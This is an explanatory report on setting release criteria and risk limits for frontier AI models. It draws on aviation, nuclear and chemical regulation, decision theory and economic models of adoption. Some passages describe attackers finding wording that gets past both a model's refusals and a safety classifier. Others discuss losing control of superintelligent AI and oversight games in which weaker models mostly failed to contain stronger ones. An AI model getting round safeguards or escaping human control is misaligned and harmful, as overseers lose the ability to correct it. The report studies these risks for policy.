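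Leaving a harm out of the release criteria also limits what developers learn about it, because they build tests and safeguards for the harms that the criteria cover. Evidence on those harms improves, while the omitted harms stay vague and are left out again for that reason. Concentration of power is especially awkward because the developer may be the one gaining it. If a company comes to control a service that a government depends on, it will record the result as revenue, so a calculation in dollars can count the harm as a benefit.

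A serious objection is that vague harms can become pretexts for withholding a model. A government could cite "harm to democracy" to block a model that helps the opposition, and a developer could cite "erosion of trust" to keep a useful model from its critics. Writing scenarios before anyone has tested the model makes this abuse harder, because whoever wants to stop the release has to say which level the harm would reach, how likely that is and why.

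## Can limits from aviation, nuclear power and chemical plants be used for AI?

Most regulators of aircraft, nuclear reactors and chemical plants have set limits on the probability of a given harm without pricing deaths. Under American rules, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely may have a probability of at most 1 in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues report that, for a British nuclear plant, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

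A developer could adopt figures like these without deciding what a life is worth. But regulators set each one for a particular kind of danger, and the same number can permit very different harm when applied to a model used all over the world.

### What the familiar numbers limit

The aviation figure is the limit for catastrophic failures, the most severe category. *Upper bounds on tolerable risk*, an online essay that collects limits from many industries, gives the limits for less severe failures as 1 in 100,000 per flight-hour for "major" ones and 1 in 10 million for "hazardous" ones. The limit becomes a hundred times stricter with each increase in severity. Because these limits are set per flight-hour, the number of accidents they allow grows with the amount of flying. A fleet that flew 50 million hours a year at exactly the catastrophic limit would average one such failure every 20 years.

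The rule covers only technical failures, which are one of several causes of passenger deaths. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025), a paper on using weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones, cites a different American limit, a fatality rate of 1 in 100,000 per hour, which is ten thousand times looser. People who ask for AI to be "as safe as flying" therefore need to specify which limit they mean.

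The nuclear limits cap the risk to each person, however many people are exposed. That works for a power station, where only the people nearby face much danger. If a frontier model exposed all 8 billion people to the "broadly acceptable" risk of 1 in a million a year, it would kill 8,000 people a year on average. At the upper limit of 1 in 10,000, it would kill 800,000.

Many regulators use the same limit of 1 in a million for the risk to an individual. Koessler and colleagues find that most regulators seem to have reviewed limits from other industries or countries and copied them, so their agreement is weaker evidence for the number than if each had reached it independently.

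### A curve for accidents that kill many people

Regulators often limit disaster risk with a frequency–fatality (F–N) curve, which can replace the cells of a risk matrix. The curve limits how often accidents that kill N or more people may happen each year, and an activity has to stay below it at every value of N.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator for workplace safety, fixed one point on such a curve. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) proposes that an accident killing 50 people or more is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. To extend that point to larger accidents, someone has to choose how fast the tolerable frequency falls:

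*highest tolerable frequency of N or more deaths = 1/5,000 × (50/N)ᵃ*

The allowed frequency is inversely proportional to the number of deaths if *a* is 1, and to the square of that number if *a* is 2. When *a* is 2, an accident that kills twenty times as many people must be 400 times rarer.

| Deaths | Limit if *a* = 1 | Limit if *a* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million |
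| 10 million | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 200 trillion |
| 8 billion | 1 in 800 billion | about 1 in 10²⁰ |

HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for chemical sites and since withdrawn, assumes that *a* is 1. It mentions then-recent research that questioned adding extra aversion to large accidents.

A curve avoids two of the invented matrix's faults. First, it has no open-ended last column, so it sets a limit even for very large accidents. A 1 in 200,000 chance of 10 million deaths passed under the matrix as only Risky, but it is 5,000 times the limit set by even the gentler line. Second, the curve applies to all accidents above a given size together, so a developer can't pass by splitting one danger into twenty scenarios.

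HSE based the British benchmark on a political judgment about one place, the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. After Parliament had discussed the reports and improvements had been made, ministers judged the risk to people living nearby to be just tolerable. HSE warns that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. A frontier AI model surely resembles a chemical works even less than those do.

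Other countries have drawn the line elsewhere. Here are the yearly limits for an accident that kills 1,000 people:

| Rule | Unacceptable above | Acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| British, transport of dangerous substances | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| British 50-death benchmark with *a* = 1, as the withdrawn guidance extends it | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Swiss, fixed installations and tunnels | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion |

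The first and last rows come from a survey cited by Koessler and colleagues, which found that the acceptable frequency for 1,000 deaths ranges from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹ a year, a factor of 100,000. A yearly risk of 1 in 100 million is acceptable under the limit in the first row but 1,000 times too high under the limit in the last. Steeper curves or different definitions of a single activity could explain part of the gap. Still, a promise to follow "industry standards" for mass-casualty risk would constrain a developer very little.

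### Three regions, and money in the middle one

Each row of that table has two limits, which divide risks into three regions. In HSE's framework, a risk in the top region is unacceptable whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons. In the bottom region, the regulator doesn't usually require further reductions in risk. In the middle region, an operator may continue only if it keeps the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a standard that goes back to a British law of 1974.

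Under the chemical-site guidance, operators apply the standard by asking what more they could do and why they haven't done it. They can reject a measure as too expensive only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. To test this, they divide the cost by the money value of the harm the measure would prevent, with each avoided death valued at about £1.65 million in 2008. They can refuse the measure if the ratio exceeds a cut-off, which is at least 1 and rises with the risk, perhaps to 10 near the upper limit. According to the guidance, nobody has worked out how the cut-off should rise.

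So decisions in the middle region depend on a money value for life, which the limits avoided. The earlier $60 million safeguard costs $20 million per death avoided, or 1.4 times a value of $14.2 million per life. The developer could refuse it if the cut-off were 1 but would have to adopt it if the cut-off were 2. With a cut-off of 10, the developer would have to spend up to $142 million per death avoided. The choice of cut-off can therefore matter more than whether a life is valued at $7 million or $26 million.

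The ratio cannot be calculated for harms without a money value, so nobody can say whether a safeguard against election interference costs ten times what it is worth. HSE partly avoids this problem by first requiring recognised good practice, whatever the risk estimate. For example, a rule that every site must fit a certain valve can be applied without putting a price on the harm it prevents.

Good practice also does most of the work in Britain. HSE remarks that its upper limits for individuals "rarely bite". The limit for workers is a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year, but in 1999/2000 the actual rate in construction was about 1 in 21,000. The limit for the public is 1 in 10,000, and the actual risk from domestic gas was about 1 in 1.5 million. The limit for mass accidents was softer still, since the withdrawn guidance states that HSE did not enforce improvements where only that kind of risk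 was high. (As of June 2025, HSE was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but had no intention of changing the framework's principles.)

The framework is awkward to apply to AI because its numerical limits are easy to copy but depend on decades of settled engineering practice, and frontier developers are still working out their own practices. Critics in the industries that already use ALARP also call it vague and say it encourages excessive caution and holds back innovation.

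### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Engineers check that an aircraft meets the aviation limit by measuring how often its parts fail and combining the results, rather than by flying it for a billion hours. Suppose either of two systems can land the plane, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

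AI developers also stack safeguards. Suppose a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests and a classifier blocks 99% of the rest. Multiplying the two failure rates gives a dangerous request a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through. But attackers look for wording that defeats both layers rather than sending requests at random, and once they find it they can use it repeatedly and share it. The chance of getting through may therefore rise from close to zero to close to one within a day, and averaging the two would not help anyone decide whether to release the model.

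Aviation's one-in-a-billion rule does not cover hijacking. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) points out that the American aviation regulator addresses deliberate misuse mainly by controlling access, screening personnel and preventing unauthorised activity. The nearest equivalents for AI are vetting users and securing the model's weights. These measures are probably more worth borrowing from aviation than the one-in-a-billion limit.

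There are too few incidents to check whether a system meets a very small risk limit, so a developer that claimed to meet a one-in-a-billion limit would mostly be reporting its assessors' confidence. Even *Upper bounds on tolerable risk*, which argues that people should accept far less risk from superintelligence than from a skyscraper, says regulators should not demand fake low probabilities.

Regulators would also have to decide whose risk to count. American nuclear rules count people within 1 mile of the plant for one limit and within 50 miles for another, but a frontier model could harm people anywhere. Scaling the individual limit up to the whole world would permit thousands of deaths a year. If regulators instead treated the model as a single factory and allowed a 1 in 5,000 chance of 50 deaths anywhere on Earth, the rule might be so strict that a popular messaging app would fail it,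 because people who plan attacks use messaging apps.

The factory rule also depends on what counts as one factory. HSE applies its benchmark to "a single major industrial activity", such as a pipeline, a railway line, or all the chemical units that one company controls at one location. A country with 500 such sites, each at the limit, would average one accident with 50 or more deaths every ten years. The total risk the public tolerates is thus much larger than the published figure, and nobody has set it directly.

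For AI, someone would have to set a limit on the total risk and divide it among models. Suppose a society tolerates a 1 in 100,000 annual chance of an AI-enabled attack that kills 1,000 people, and ten developers each have five models in use. Each model's equal share is 1 in 5 million a year. If an eleventh developer arrives, either everyone's share shrinks or the total goes up. Even a careful developer can't solve this alone, because it doesn't control how many others there are.

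Developers could instead measure only the risk that a release adds to what already exists. Koessler and colleagues warn that this may lead each company to behave recklessly partly because it expects its rivals to. Raman and colleagues call this approach a slippery slope, especially for open weights, which stay in the baseline forever. If every new model added 10% to the existing risk, and assessors approved any increase that small, the risk would be 2.6 times as high after ten releases and nearly 11 times as high after 25. Assessors could prevent this buildup by measuring every release against the risk at a fixed date.

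### Limits proposed for AI

Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, have tried to write limits for AI directly. They cover eight kinds of risk, from biological weapons to discrimination and economic disruption. They hold that no benefit could excuse a failure to make reasonable efforts to avoid intolerable risks, which correspond to the top region in HSE's framework.

They want a wide margin below it. A release should already count as over the limit when it brings a "substantial" increase in risk, meaning more than a detectable one. For example, they consider a 10% gain on one measure, such as the accuracy of a model's answers, detectable but too small to count. They don't want to punish developers for testing carefully enough to find small effects. For open weights, they suggest setting the limit about halfway to the level of a human expert. Because users can get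 round nearly all safeguards, they think some limits should ignore safeguards.

They mostly leave out probability. Their example of a severity scale starts with 0–10 deaths and 11–100 deaths, and they imagine scales running up to 10 million, but they attach no yearly frequency to any band. Their sample limit for misinformation gives the increase in reach as "x%". They expect regulators and others to fill in the figures. An industrial limit drawn as an F–N curve needs both a number of deaths and a frequency, and their scale gives only the deaths.

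The decision then depends on the word "substantial". For chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, the proposed limit is a model "substantially more useful" than sources such as the internet and the scientific literature. Three months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025), by the same researchers, quotes the company's description of "substantially increased risk in certain parts of the bioweapons acquisition pathway". According to the paper, Anthropic decided that this was not a major new risk, added safeguards and released the model. A critic could say that the model had crossed the Berkeley limit, and Anthropic could reply that "certain parts" of a pathway are not a weapon. The wording of the limit doesn't settle which is right.

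Engels and colleagues, who include the physicist Max Tegmark, propose measuring the gravest risk with a single number, the Compton constant, which is the probability that humans lose control of a superintelligent AI. It is named after the physicist Arthur Compton. In a story they describe as apocryphal, he supported the first nuclear test in 1945 after estimating that the chance of it igniting the atmosphere was below 3 in 100,000.

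They also consider what happens when society takes the gamble repeatedly. If each new generation of AI brings the same chance *p* of permanent loss of control, the chance of still being in control after *n* generations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. From this they derive a half-life, the time until that chance falls to one half. The last column assumes a new generation every six months:

| Chance of losing control, per generation | Generations until even odds | Years |
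|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 69 | 34 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 346 |
| 3 in 100,000 | 23,100 | 11,600 |

A 1% risk that looks tolerable for one release adds up to about 50% over a working life. The formula assumes that the risk never changes, which is unlikely, but it shows that a limit on the risk per release does little to limit the total risk unless the number of releases is also limited.

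Nobody has measured the constant. Engels and colleagues cite estimates that range from negligible (Yann LeCun) to 10–20% (Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic) to so high that losing control is the default outcome (Geoffrey Hinton). Tegmark calculated 90%, according to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). That is close to the results of three of the four test games in the paper. In those three, a weaker model tried to catch or contain a stronger one and failed 86% to 91% of the time. In the fourth, a debate, it failed 48% of the time. The games were simple, and Engels and colleagues call for more realistic versions before anyone treats the results as estimates of the real risk.

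Tegmark wants the companies to calculate the constant themselves. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'", he said, as quoted in PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. Agreeing on one method would at least reveal where the companies' assumptions differ. But a release rule also needs a limit to compare the estimated constant with. Compton's own figure would be a strange choice because, for an event that could kill 8 billion people, it is about 24 million times looser than the more lenient British line.

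### Who may set the limit?

Developers now largely set their own limits, and some state none. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores one developer's policy 0% for risk tolerance because it found no tolerance stated or implied. It also gives a score of 0% for consulting the public or regulators about risk tolerance. Newman and colleagues compare AI with food and medicines, where the law does not let manufacturers be the only judges of safety. In a 2024 survey cited by Raman and colleagues, 51% to 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set the limits for intolerable risk.

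The Canvey Island case shows how a limit can be set legitimately. Ministers answerable to Parliament examined a particular danger to particular people, demanded improvements and accepted the remaining risk. But no legislature represents everyone a frontier model could harm. Raman and colleagues add that damage a rich country could absorb might be a catastrophe for a poor one, so even honest regulators will disagree. A strict country can block a hosted model at home, but it can't keep out a pandemic started with a model released elsewhere. For harms that spread across borders, and for open weights, the most permissive country's limit in effect applies to everyone.

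Surveys offer some evidence of what the public would accept. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 94% of 933 Australians surveyed expect AI systems to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation. This expectation is easy to agree with because it mentions no cost, and some respondents may have been thinking of everyday products rather than catastrophes.

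The questions that state a trade-off are more informative. In the survey, 80% favoured delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported even a 50-year delay. Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. In Jones's economic models, by contrast, a risk of up to 29% is acceptable if AI makes people very rich and halves the death rate. Probably the models leave out something that people care about, and people also answer differently when they have no real choice to make. A survey that stops at 1% also can't show whether people would accept a risk of 1 in a million.

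The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports the views of 111 national security professionals chosen for their experience. A majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, supported the work.

Developers, regulators and the public could easily end up with limits that differ by a factor of a million. How much this matters depends on the risk estimates. The forecasters whom Noetel cites put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2% and 12%. Spread evenly over 75 years, even 2% is about 1 in 3,700 a year, more often than HSE would tolerate an accident that kills 50 people near a chemical plant. Anyone who accepts those forecasts will conclude that AI development exceeds almost all of these limits. Someone who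 agrees with LeCun will think that it easily passes the 1% test, but could not prove that it meets a limit of one in a billion. A very strict limit therefore works mainly as a burden of proof, because the developer may not release a model unless someone can show that the risk is that small.

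## Which rules can decide when probabilities are unknown?

A developer that cannot estimate a risk still has to choose a release condition. Decision theorists call this a decision under ignorance. The philosopher Martin Smith notes in *How to Model Lexical Priority* that people in this position may want a rule based only on how good or bad each outcome would be.

Suppose a new model will turn out to be either benign or dangerous, and the developer scores the outcomes like this (the numbers are invented):

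| | Model is benign | Model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | 10 | −100 |
| Restricted release | 4 | −5 |

### Four rules for the same choice

Under maximin, the developer chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is −5 if it restricts the release and −100 if it doesn't, so it restricts the release.

Under minimax regret, the developer compares how far each option could fall short of the better one. If the model is benign, restricted release scores 6 points less than public release. If the model is dangerous, public release scores 95 points less than restricted release. The largest possible regret is therefore 95 for public release and 6 for restricted release, so the developer again chooses restricted release.

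Expected value requires a probability. If *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, the two options are worth:

- Public release: 10 × (1 − *p*) − 100 × *p* = 10 − 110*p*
- Restricted release: 4 × (1 − *p*) − 5 × *p* = 4 − 9*p*

Public release is better only if *p* is below 6/101, or about 6%. The developer only needs to know whether *p* is above or below that threshold.

A fourth rule is to calculate each option's expected value at the least favourable probability in the experts' range. If experts put the chance of harm anywhere between 1% and 20%, the developer uses 20%. Public release is then worth −12 and restricted release 2.2, so the developer restricts release. This rule is less extreme than maximin because the developer would choose public release if the experts narrowed their range to 1–5%.

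Maximin's great advantage for harms without a price is that it needs only a ranking of the outcomes. Changing the −100 to −6 or minus a million would not change the choice. Maximin also escapes the dismal theorem because it doesn't multiply losses by probabilities.

The other three rules need benefits and harms on a common scale, which brings back the pricing problem. Suppose a critic says the developer has undervalued the benefits, and that the 10 and the 4 should be 160 and 64. The maximum regret would then be 96 points for restricted release and 95 for public release, so minimax regret would switch to favouring public release. The break-even probability for expected value would rise from 6% to about 50%. To answer the critic, the developer has to say how much benefit makes up for a given harm.

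But maximin is too cautious to use for every release. If the developer adds "no release" to the table, with a score of 0 in both columns, maximin favours it over restricted release. It would also favour "no release" for any other model that could do more harm than good, however unlikely that outcome was.

Minimax regret still favours restricted release in that case, but it has a different fault, because adding an option that nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose the developer also considers open weights, worth 120 if the model is benign and −1,000 if it is dangerous. Restricted release could now fall short of the best option by up to 116 points and public release by only 110, so the rule favours public release, although neither option's payoffs have changed.

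### Precaution, and the cost of delay

In law, the precautionary principle resembles maximin. Its strong form puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a possible risk, and requires regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, rejects this version because inaction creates risks too, so the principle "leads in no direction at all". If a developer withholds a model that would have led to a cancer drug a year sooner, patients it could have saved die in the meantime, so the principle forbids both withholding the model and releasing it.

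*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) defends a narrower version, which calls for special precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible. It gives three grounds. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future. And risk, where people know the probabilities, differs from uncertainty, where they don't. A regulator who followed this version would restrict the model in the table if the −100 stood for a catastrophe, and would weigh costs and benefits in the usual way if it stood for a wave of petty fraud.

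The objection that delay leads to deaths still applies to the narrower version. One reply is that restricting a model does not stop all of its good uses. Suppose public release would save 1,000 lives a year through medical research, and the developer holds the model back for six months. If 90% of the benefit comes from researchers who could get trusted access during that time, the delay would lead to 50 deaths, rather than the 500 expected if no one had access.

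Another reply is that a regulator can end a mistaken delay but can't undo a catastrophe. That is true, but ending the delay wouldn't undo the harm it had already done to the 50 people.

Neither reply helps much if delay could also lead to a catastrophe, for example by letting a less careful rival get ahead. The principle then calls for precautions against both release and delay, so the regulator still has to compare likelihoods. Since any developer can claim that a less careful rival would get ahead, a regulator should ask for evidence before accepting the claim.

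### Constraints that no benefit can outweigh

Some people would rather forbid certain acts than weigh their consequences. A rule such as "never release a model that will help someone commit mass murder" can be applied without pricing the harm, because no benefit can justify breaking it. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) proposes a milder version, which would judge AI systems by their effect on several kinds of well-being and not let gains in one conceal serious losses in another.

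The difficulty is that nobody knows in advance whether a release will break the rule. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three ways to apply an absolute prohibition to an act that only might violate it:

- **Forbid any chance above zero.** Almost everything has some chance of helping a murderer, including a spreadsheet program, so the rule would forbid almost everything.
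- **Forbid only certain violations.** Almost nothing is certain, so the rule would hardly ever apply.
- **Set a cut-off.** Below some probability, benefits can justify the act, and above it they can't.

The third leads to a paradox. Suppose the cut-off is 1%, and a developer has two very useful models, each with an independent 0.6% chance of helping someone commit mass murder. The rule allows each release on its own but forbids releasing both, because the chance that at least one model does so is then about 1.2%.

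Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised the problem with a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A bystander can save them only by shooting the skier, but doesn't know whether the skier means to kill them. Suppose the bystander may shoot anyone who is sufficiently likely to be guilty. With two skiers and two avalanches, shooting each may then be permissible even though shooting both makes it too likely that an innocent person is shot.

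Huemer applies the same reasoning to criminal courts, using the rule that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. A court that required certainty of guilt could convict nobody, and a system with any lower standard will almost certainly punish some innocent people.

A developer can avoid the paradox by applying the cut-off to all its releases in a year instead of to each one. The first model then uses up 0.6 percentage points of the year's 1%. This has a drawback too, since a trivial product released in January could leave too little of the 1% for a valuable medical model in June.

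Philosophers have also tried to keep the constraint absolute while ignoring very small risks. *Kantian Decision Making Under Uncertainty* proposes a category of "morally insignificant risk", so that someone can accept a material benefit that carries a slight risk to others without treating people as having a price. In Martin Smith's version, a decision-maker compares options first by their risk to life, counting risks below a cut-off as zero, and considers lesser goods only to break ties.

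Smith then describes a case that poses a problem for any such cut-off. A person with a headache is offered one of 10 million identical pills, of which one is deadly and the rest are painkillers. With a cut-off of 1 in 5 million, the risk of death is small enough to ignore. But suppose someone lists "takes pill 1", "takes pill 2" and so on as separate outcomes. Each has a 1 in 10 million chance, so every outcome, good or bad, is below the cut-off and there is nothing left to compare.

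Smith proposes ignoring outcomes that would be abnormal, not outcomes that are merely improbable. It is unclear how much this would help with AI, because criminals regularly misuse new tools, so such misuse would not be abnormal. A regulator could more simply group all the ways of killing 1,000 or more people into one outcome, as an F–N curve does.

### The value of waiting

All these rules treat the release as a single choice, but a developer can often learn something before committing. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that when one option is irreversible and better information is coming, keeping the other options open has a value of its own, even for someone who is not risk-averse.

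Suppose the hypothetical model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and the developer can run a restricted trial to find out whether it is. If the model is benign, the developer loses 3 points through the delay and then releases it to the public. If the model is dangerous, the developer loses 5 points from the trial and doesn't release it to the public.

| Option | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
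| Irrevocable public release now | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 | 4.5 |
| Permanent restriction | 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 5 | 3.55 |
| Restricted trial, then decide | 0.95 × 7 − 0.05 × 5 | 6.4 |

Without the trial, public release would have been the best choice, because the 5% chance of danger is below the 6% break-even point. With the trial available, immediate release is best only if that chance is below about 3%. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) recommends this kind of caution for irreversible harms when regulators know little about their size or likelihood, and describes its extra cost as the price of an "option" to prevent the harm later.

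With these numbers, the trial has to detect at least 60% of dangerous models to be worth running. If it misses the danger, it wastes 3 points. If it detects only half of dangerous models and the developer releases the rest, its expected value drops to about 4.0, which is worse than releasing at once.

The trial is also worth less if the developer can reverse a public release. Suppose the model stays on the developer's servers and the developer could withdraw it after a loss of only 20 points. Immediate public access would then be worth 8.5, more than the trial. The trial is better only if the loss before withdrawal would exceed 62 points. Waiting therefore matters most for open weights and for harms that happen too fast for withdrawal to help. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* notes that government bodies recognise restricting the release of weights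 as one of the strongest safeguards, but that there is no clear procedure for deciding when to use it.

Staged release puts the idea into practice. In 2019 OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, in four steps from February to November, starting with the smallest version. OpenAI could not take back weights it had published, but it could still have withheld the larger versions. Today a developer would more likely start with hosted access and publish the weights last, if at all.

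Users of a hosted model, however, cannot retrain it or remove its safeguards, so a year without incidents on the developer's servers is weak evidence of what attackers would do with a copy of the weights. Before publishing the weights, the developer would itself have to retrain the model for harmful tasks and test the result.

### How slowly should a society adopt a risky technology?

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman extend the analysis of the value of waiting to a whole economy. In their model, every industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may cause a disaster. If the disaster happens, each industry that has switched may be unable to switch back, and the damage is greater the more powerful the technology is.

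Nobody knows at first whether there will be a disaster, but each year without one makes it less likely. In the main example, the initial chance of a disaster is 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes' rule, the chance falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and about 3% after 40.

An industry should switch to a new technology once the immediate gain is larger than the expected loss from being unable to switch back in a disaster. The industries that could do the least damage should switch first. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that half of the industries could not switch back, and that the damage would be one to five times an industry's output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, and almost 60 years if the new technology improves by 3.8% a year.

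Surprisingly, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly, but only if the damage from a disaster would exceed what the technology produces. Faster improvement also means greater damage, and because most of the benefits of a fast-growing technology lie far in the future, a few years' delay forfeits a small share of them. For smaller dangers, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

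The long waits also depend on the assumption that the two technologies start out equally good, which means industries lose little by waiting in the early years. In the slower-growing case, no industry switches for the first 18 years under the paper's formula. If the new technology started out 50% better, about 12% of industries should switch at once, and full adoption would take about 29 years instead of 43.

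Private companies switch too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing use of the technology, at different rates for different industries if possible. A simpler policy is a "regulatory sandbox", in which industries with low potential for harm may adopt the technology freely and others must wait until a set date. A regulator could set release conditions the same way, for instance by allowing a model in translation services some years before allowing it in power stations.

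Their model assumes that society learns just as fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, shows that this assumption matters a great deal, because if regulators learn about harms only from real use, there is generally a case for adopting AI faster to reveal problems sooner. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of the work, gives misinformation, disruption to schools and the replacement of workers as examples of harms that are hard to assess in a laboratory.

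This argument is good when harms start small and people can repair them, but poor for a pandemic, because the first evidence from real use might be the disaster itself.

Society probably learns in both ways, and *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines them. In its model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology that cannot be scaled back. The company may know more than the regulator, and it either cares less about the harm or gains more from success. The paper proves that no policy does better for the regulator in the worst case than a speed limit, which is a cap on the technology's scale at each date. The regulator revises this cap as evidence arrives.

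The regulator caps the company's speed at the level it would choose if it ran the company itself. The company may always go slower. If it does, it is holding back in case bad news arrives, and the public also gains because it worries more about harm than the company does. Among policies with this guarantee, a speed limit is also the only one the regulator would never want to abandon partway through.

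The guarantee allows for the regulator's ignorance about the company but not about the technology. To calculate the cap, the regulator still needs a starting probability that the technology is dangerous and a common scale for its benefits and harms. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore apply a kind of maximin to what the company knows and wants, and expected value to everything else.

### Giving defenders a head start

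A delay can give people time to learn, and for cyberattacks it can also give defenders time to repair software. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game with three players. An AI company first decides how long defenders will have a new model before attackers get it. The defenders and attackers then race over a few software flaws for 48 one-week rounds.

Defenders must find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait about nine weeks for users to install it. Attackers only have to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from a patch once it is released. Each step has a fixed weekly chance of success that depends on the AI model. These chances come from GPT-5.1, which played five security experts and estimated them from published test results.

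The estimates for two Anthropic models show how a head start works. Dividing 1 by the weekly chance gives the average number of weeks for each step:

| | Steps | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers with Mythos Preview | Find flaw, write exploit | 7 weeks |
| Defenders with Mythos Preview | Find flaw, write, test and ship patch | 10 weeks |
| Attackers with the older Claude Opus 4.6 | Find flaw, write exploit | 12 weeks |

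Attackers usually finish first if both sides get Mythos Preview at once, but defenders do if the attackers have only the older model.

This is also why better models don't help defenders much when everyone gets them at the same time. As the shared model improves from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks in the game rises from 0.27 to 0.34, and the defenders' losses hardly change. When the game has two flaws, the best policy for releasing Mythos Preview is to give defenders a 24-week head start. This cuts their losses by roughly a quarter compared with simultaneous release and brings the frequency of attacks back to 0.27.

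Because the inputs are so uncertain, Landolt and colleagues drew them at random 150 times for each of four past model upgrades. Some head start was the best choice in 80% to 95% of the draws. This method is useful when probabilities are unknown because a developer can look for an option that does well across most of the plausible range. There is also some practical support for a head start. Mozilla reportedly used early access to Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, about ten times as many as with Opus 4.6.

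The length of the head start is much less certain than the case for having one. With one flaw instead of two, the best window for the same release falls from 24 weeks to 12. The best window also depends on what each week of delay costs the company, and there are no public data on that. The researchers chose a cost at which a temporary head start had been best in a test case, but a head start remained best for this release at the other costs they tried.

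The game also assumes that no attacker steals the new model, fools the vetting or uses a rival's model of similar strength during the head start. A head start of 168 days is not much shorter than the time open-weight models have taken to catch up, so its last weeks may give no protection. The approach works only where defenders can fix the weakness in time. Five months of early access is long enough to patch a browser, but probably not to develop, test and distribute a vaccine.

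## Can a capability test, a comparison or a safety argument replace a risk limit?

Most of the limits and decision rules described so far need an estimate of harm, which developers rarely have. Instead, developers test what a model can do, compare it with models that people can already use, or write out an argument that releasing it is safe. They can do this without stating how many deaths they would accept. But each method still depends on a judgment about how much harm is acceptable, and that judgment is harder to find than a written limit.

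### What a test score leaves out

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or hold a model back. At the end of 2025, 9 of 12 published safety policies contained such thresholds, according to a count that Anterola and colleagues cite. Thresholds are appealing because engineers can measure a test score directly, while the yearly chance of an attack also depends on people the engineers don't know.

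Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is even easier to measure, and a developer can forecast it before training starts. But Koessler and colleagues consider it such a rough guide to danger that regulators should use it only to pick out models for closer study. Capabilities are a better guide but still an imperfect one, because the harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are, and how well everyone else has prepared.

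Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer sets its threshold at the test score where a model would raise a criminal group's chance of shutting down a hospital by 2 percentage points. If 50 groups each try once a year, a model just below the threshold adds almost one successful attack a year on average. The developer has accepted that extra attack, even if nobody at the company has calculated it. If the threshold stays at the same test score but the number of groups rises to 100, the figure doubles. It falls back to almost one if hospitals then improve their defences enough to halve the model's effect.

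This is why Koessler and colleagues want developers to derive capability thresholds from a stated limit on risk. When they wrote in 2024, companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that was. Neglecting likelihood can make a threshold too strict, for example if the people who would misuse the model have no access to it. It can also leave thresholds for different dangers at very different levels of risk, so a developer spends heavily on a small danger and little on a larger one.

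The unstated risk tolerance behind a capability threshold may be high. Anterola and colleagues note that the three largest developers base their biological thresholds on mass-casualty attacks orders of magnitude larger than California's 50-person trigger. A model that could help someone kill a few hundred people might not cross any of those developers' thresholds.

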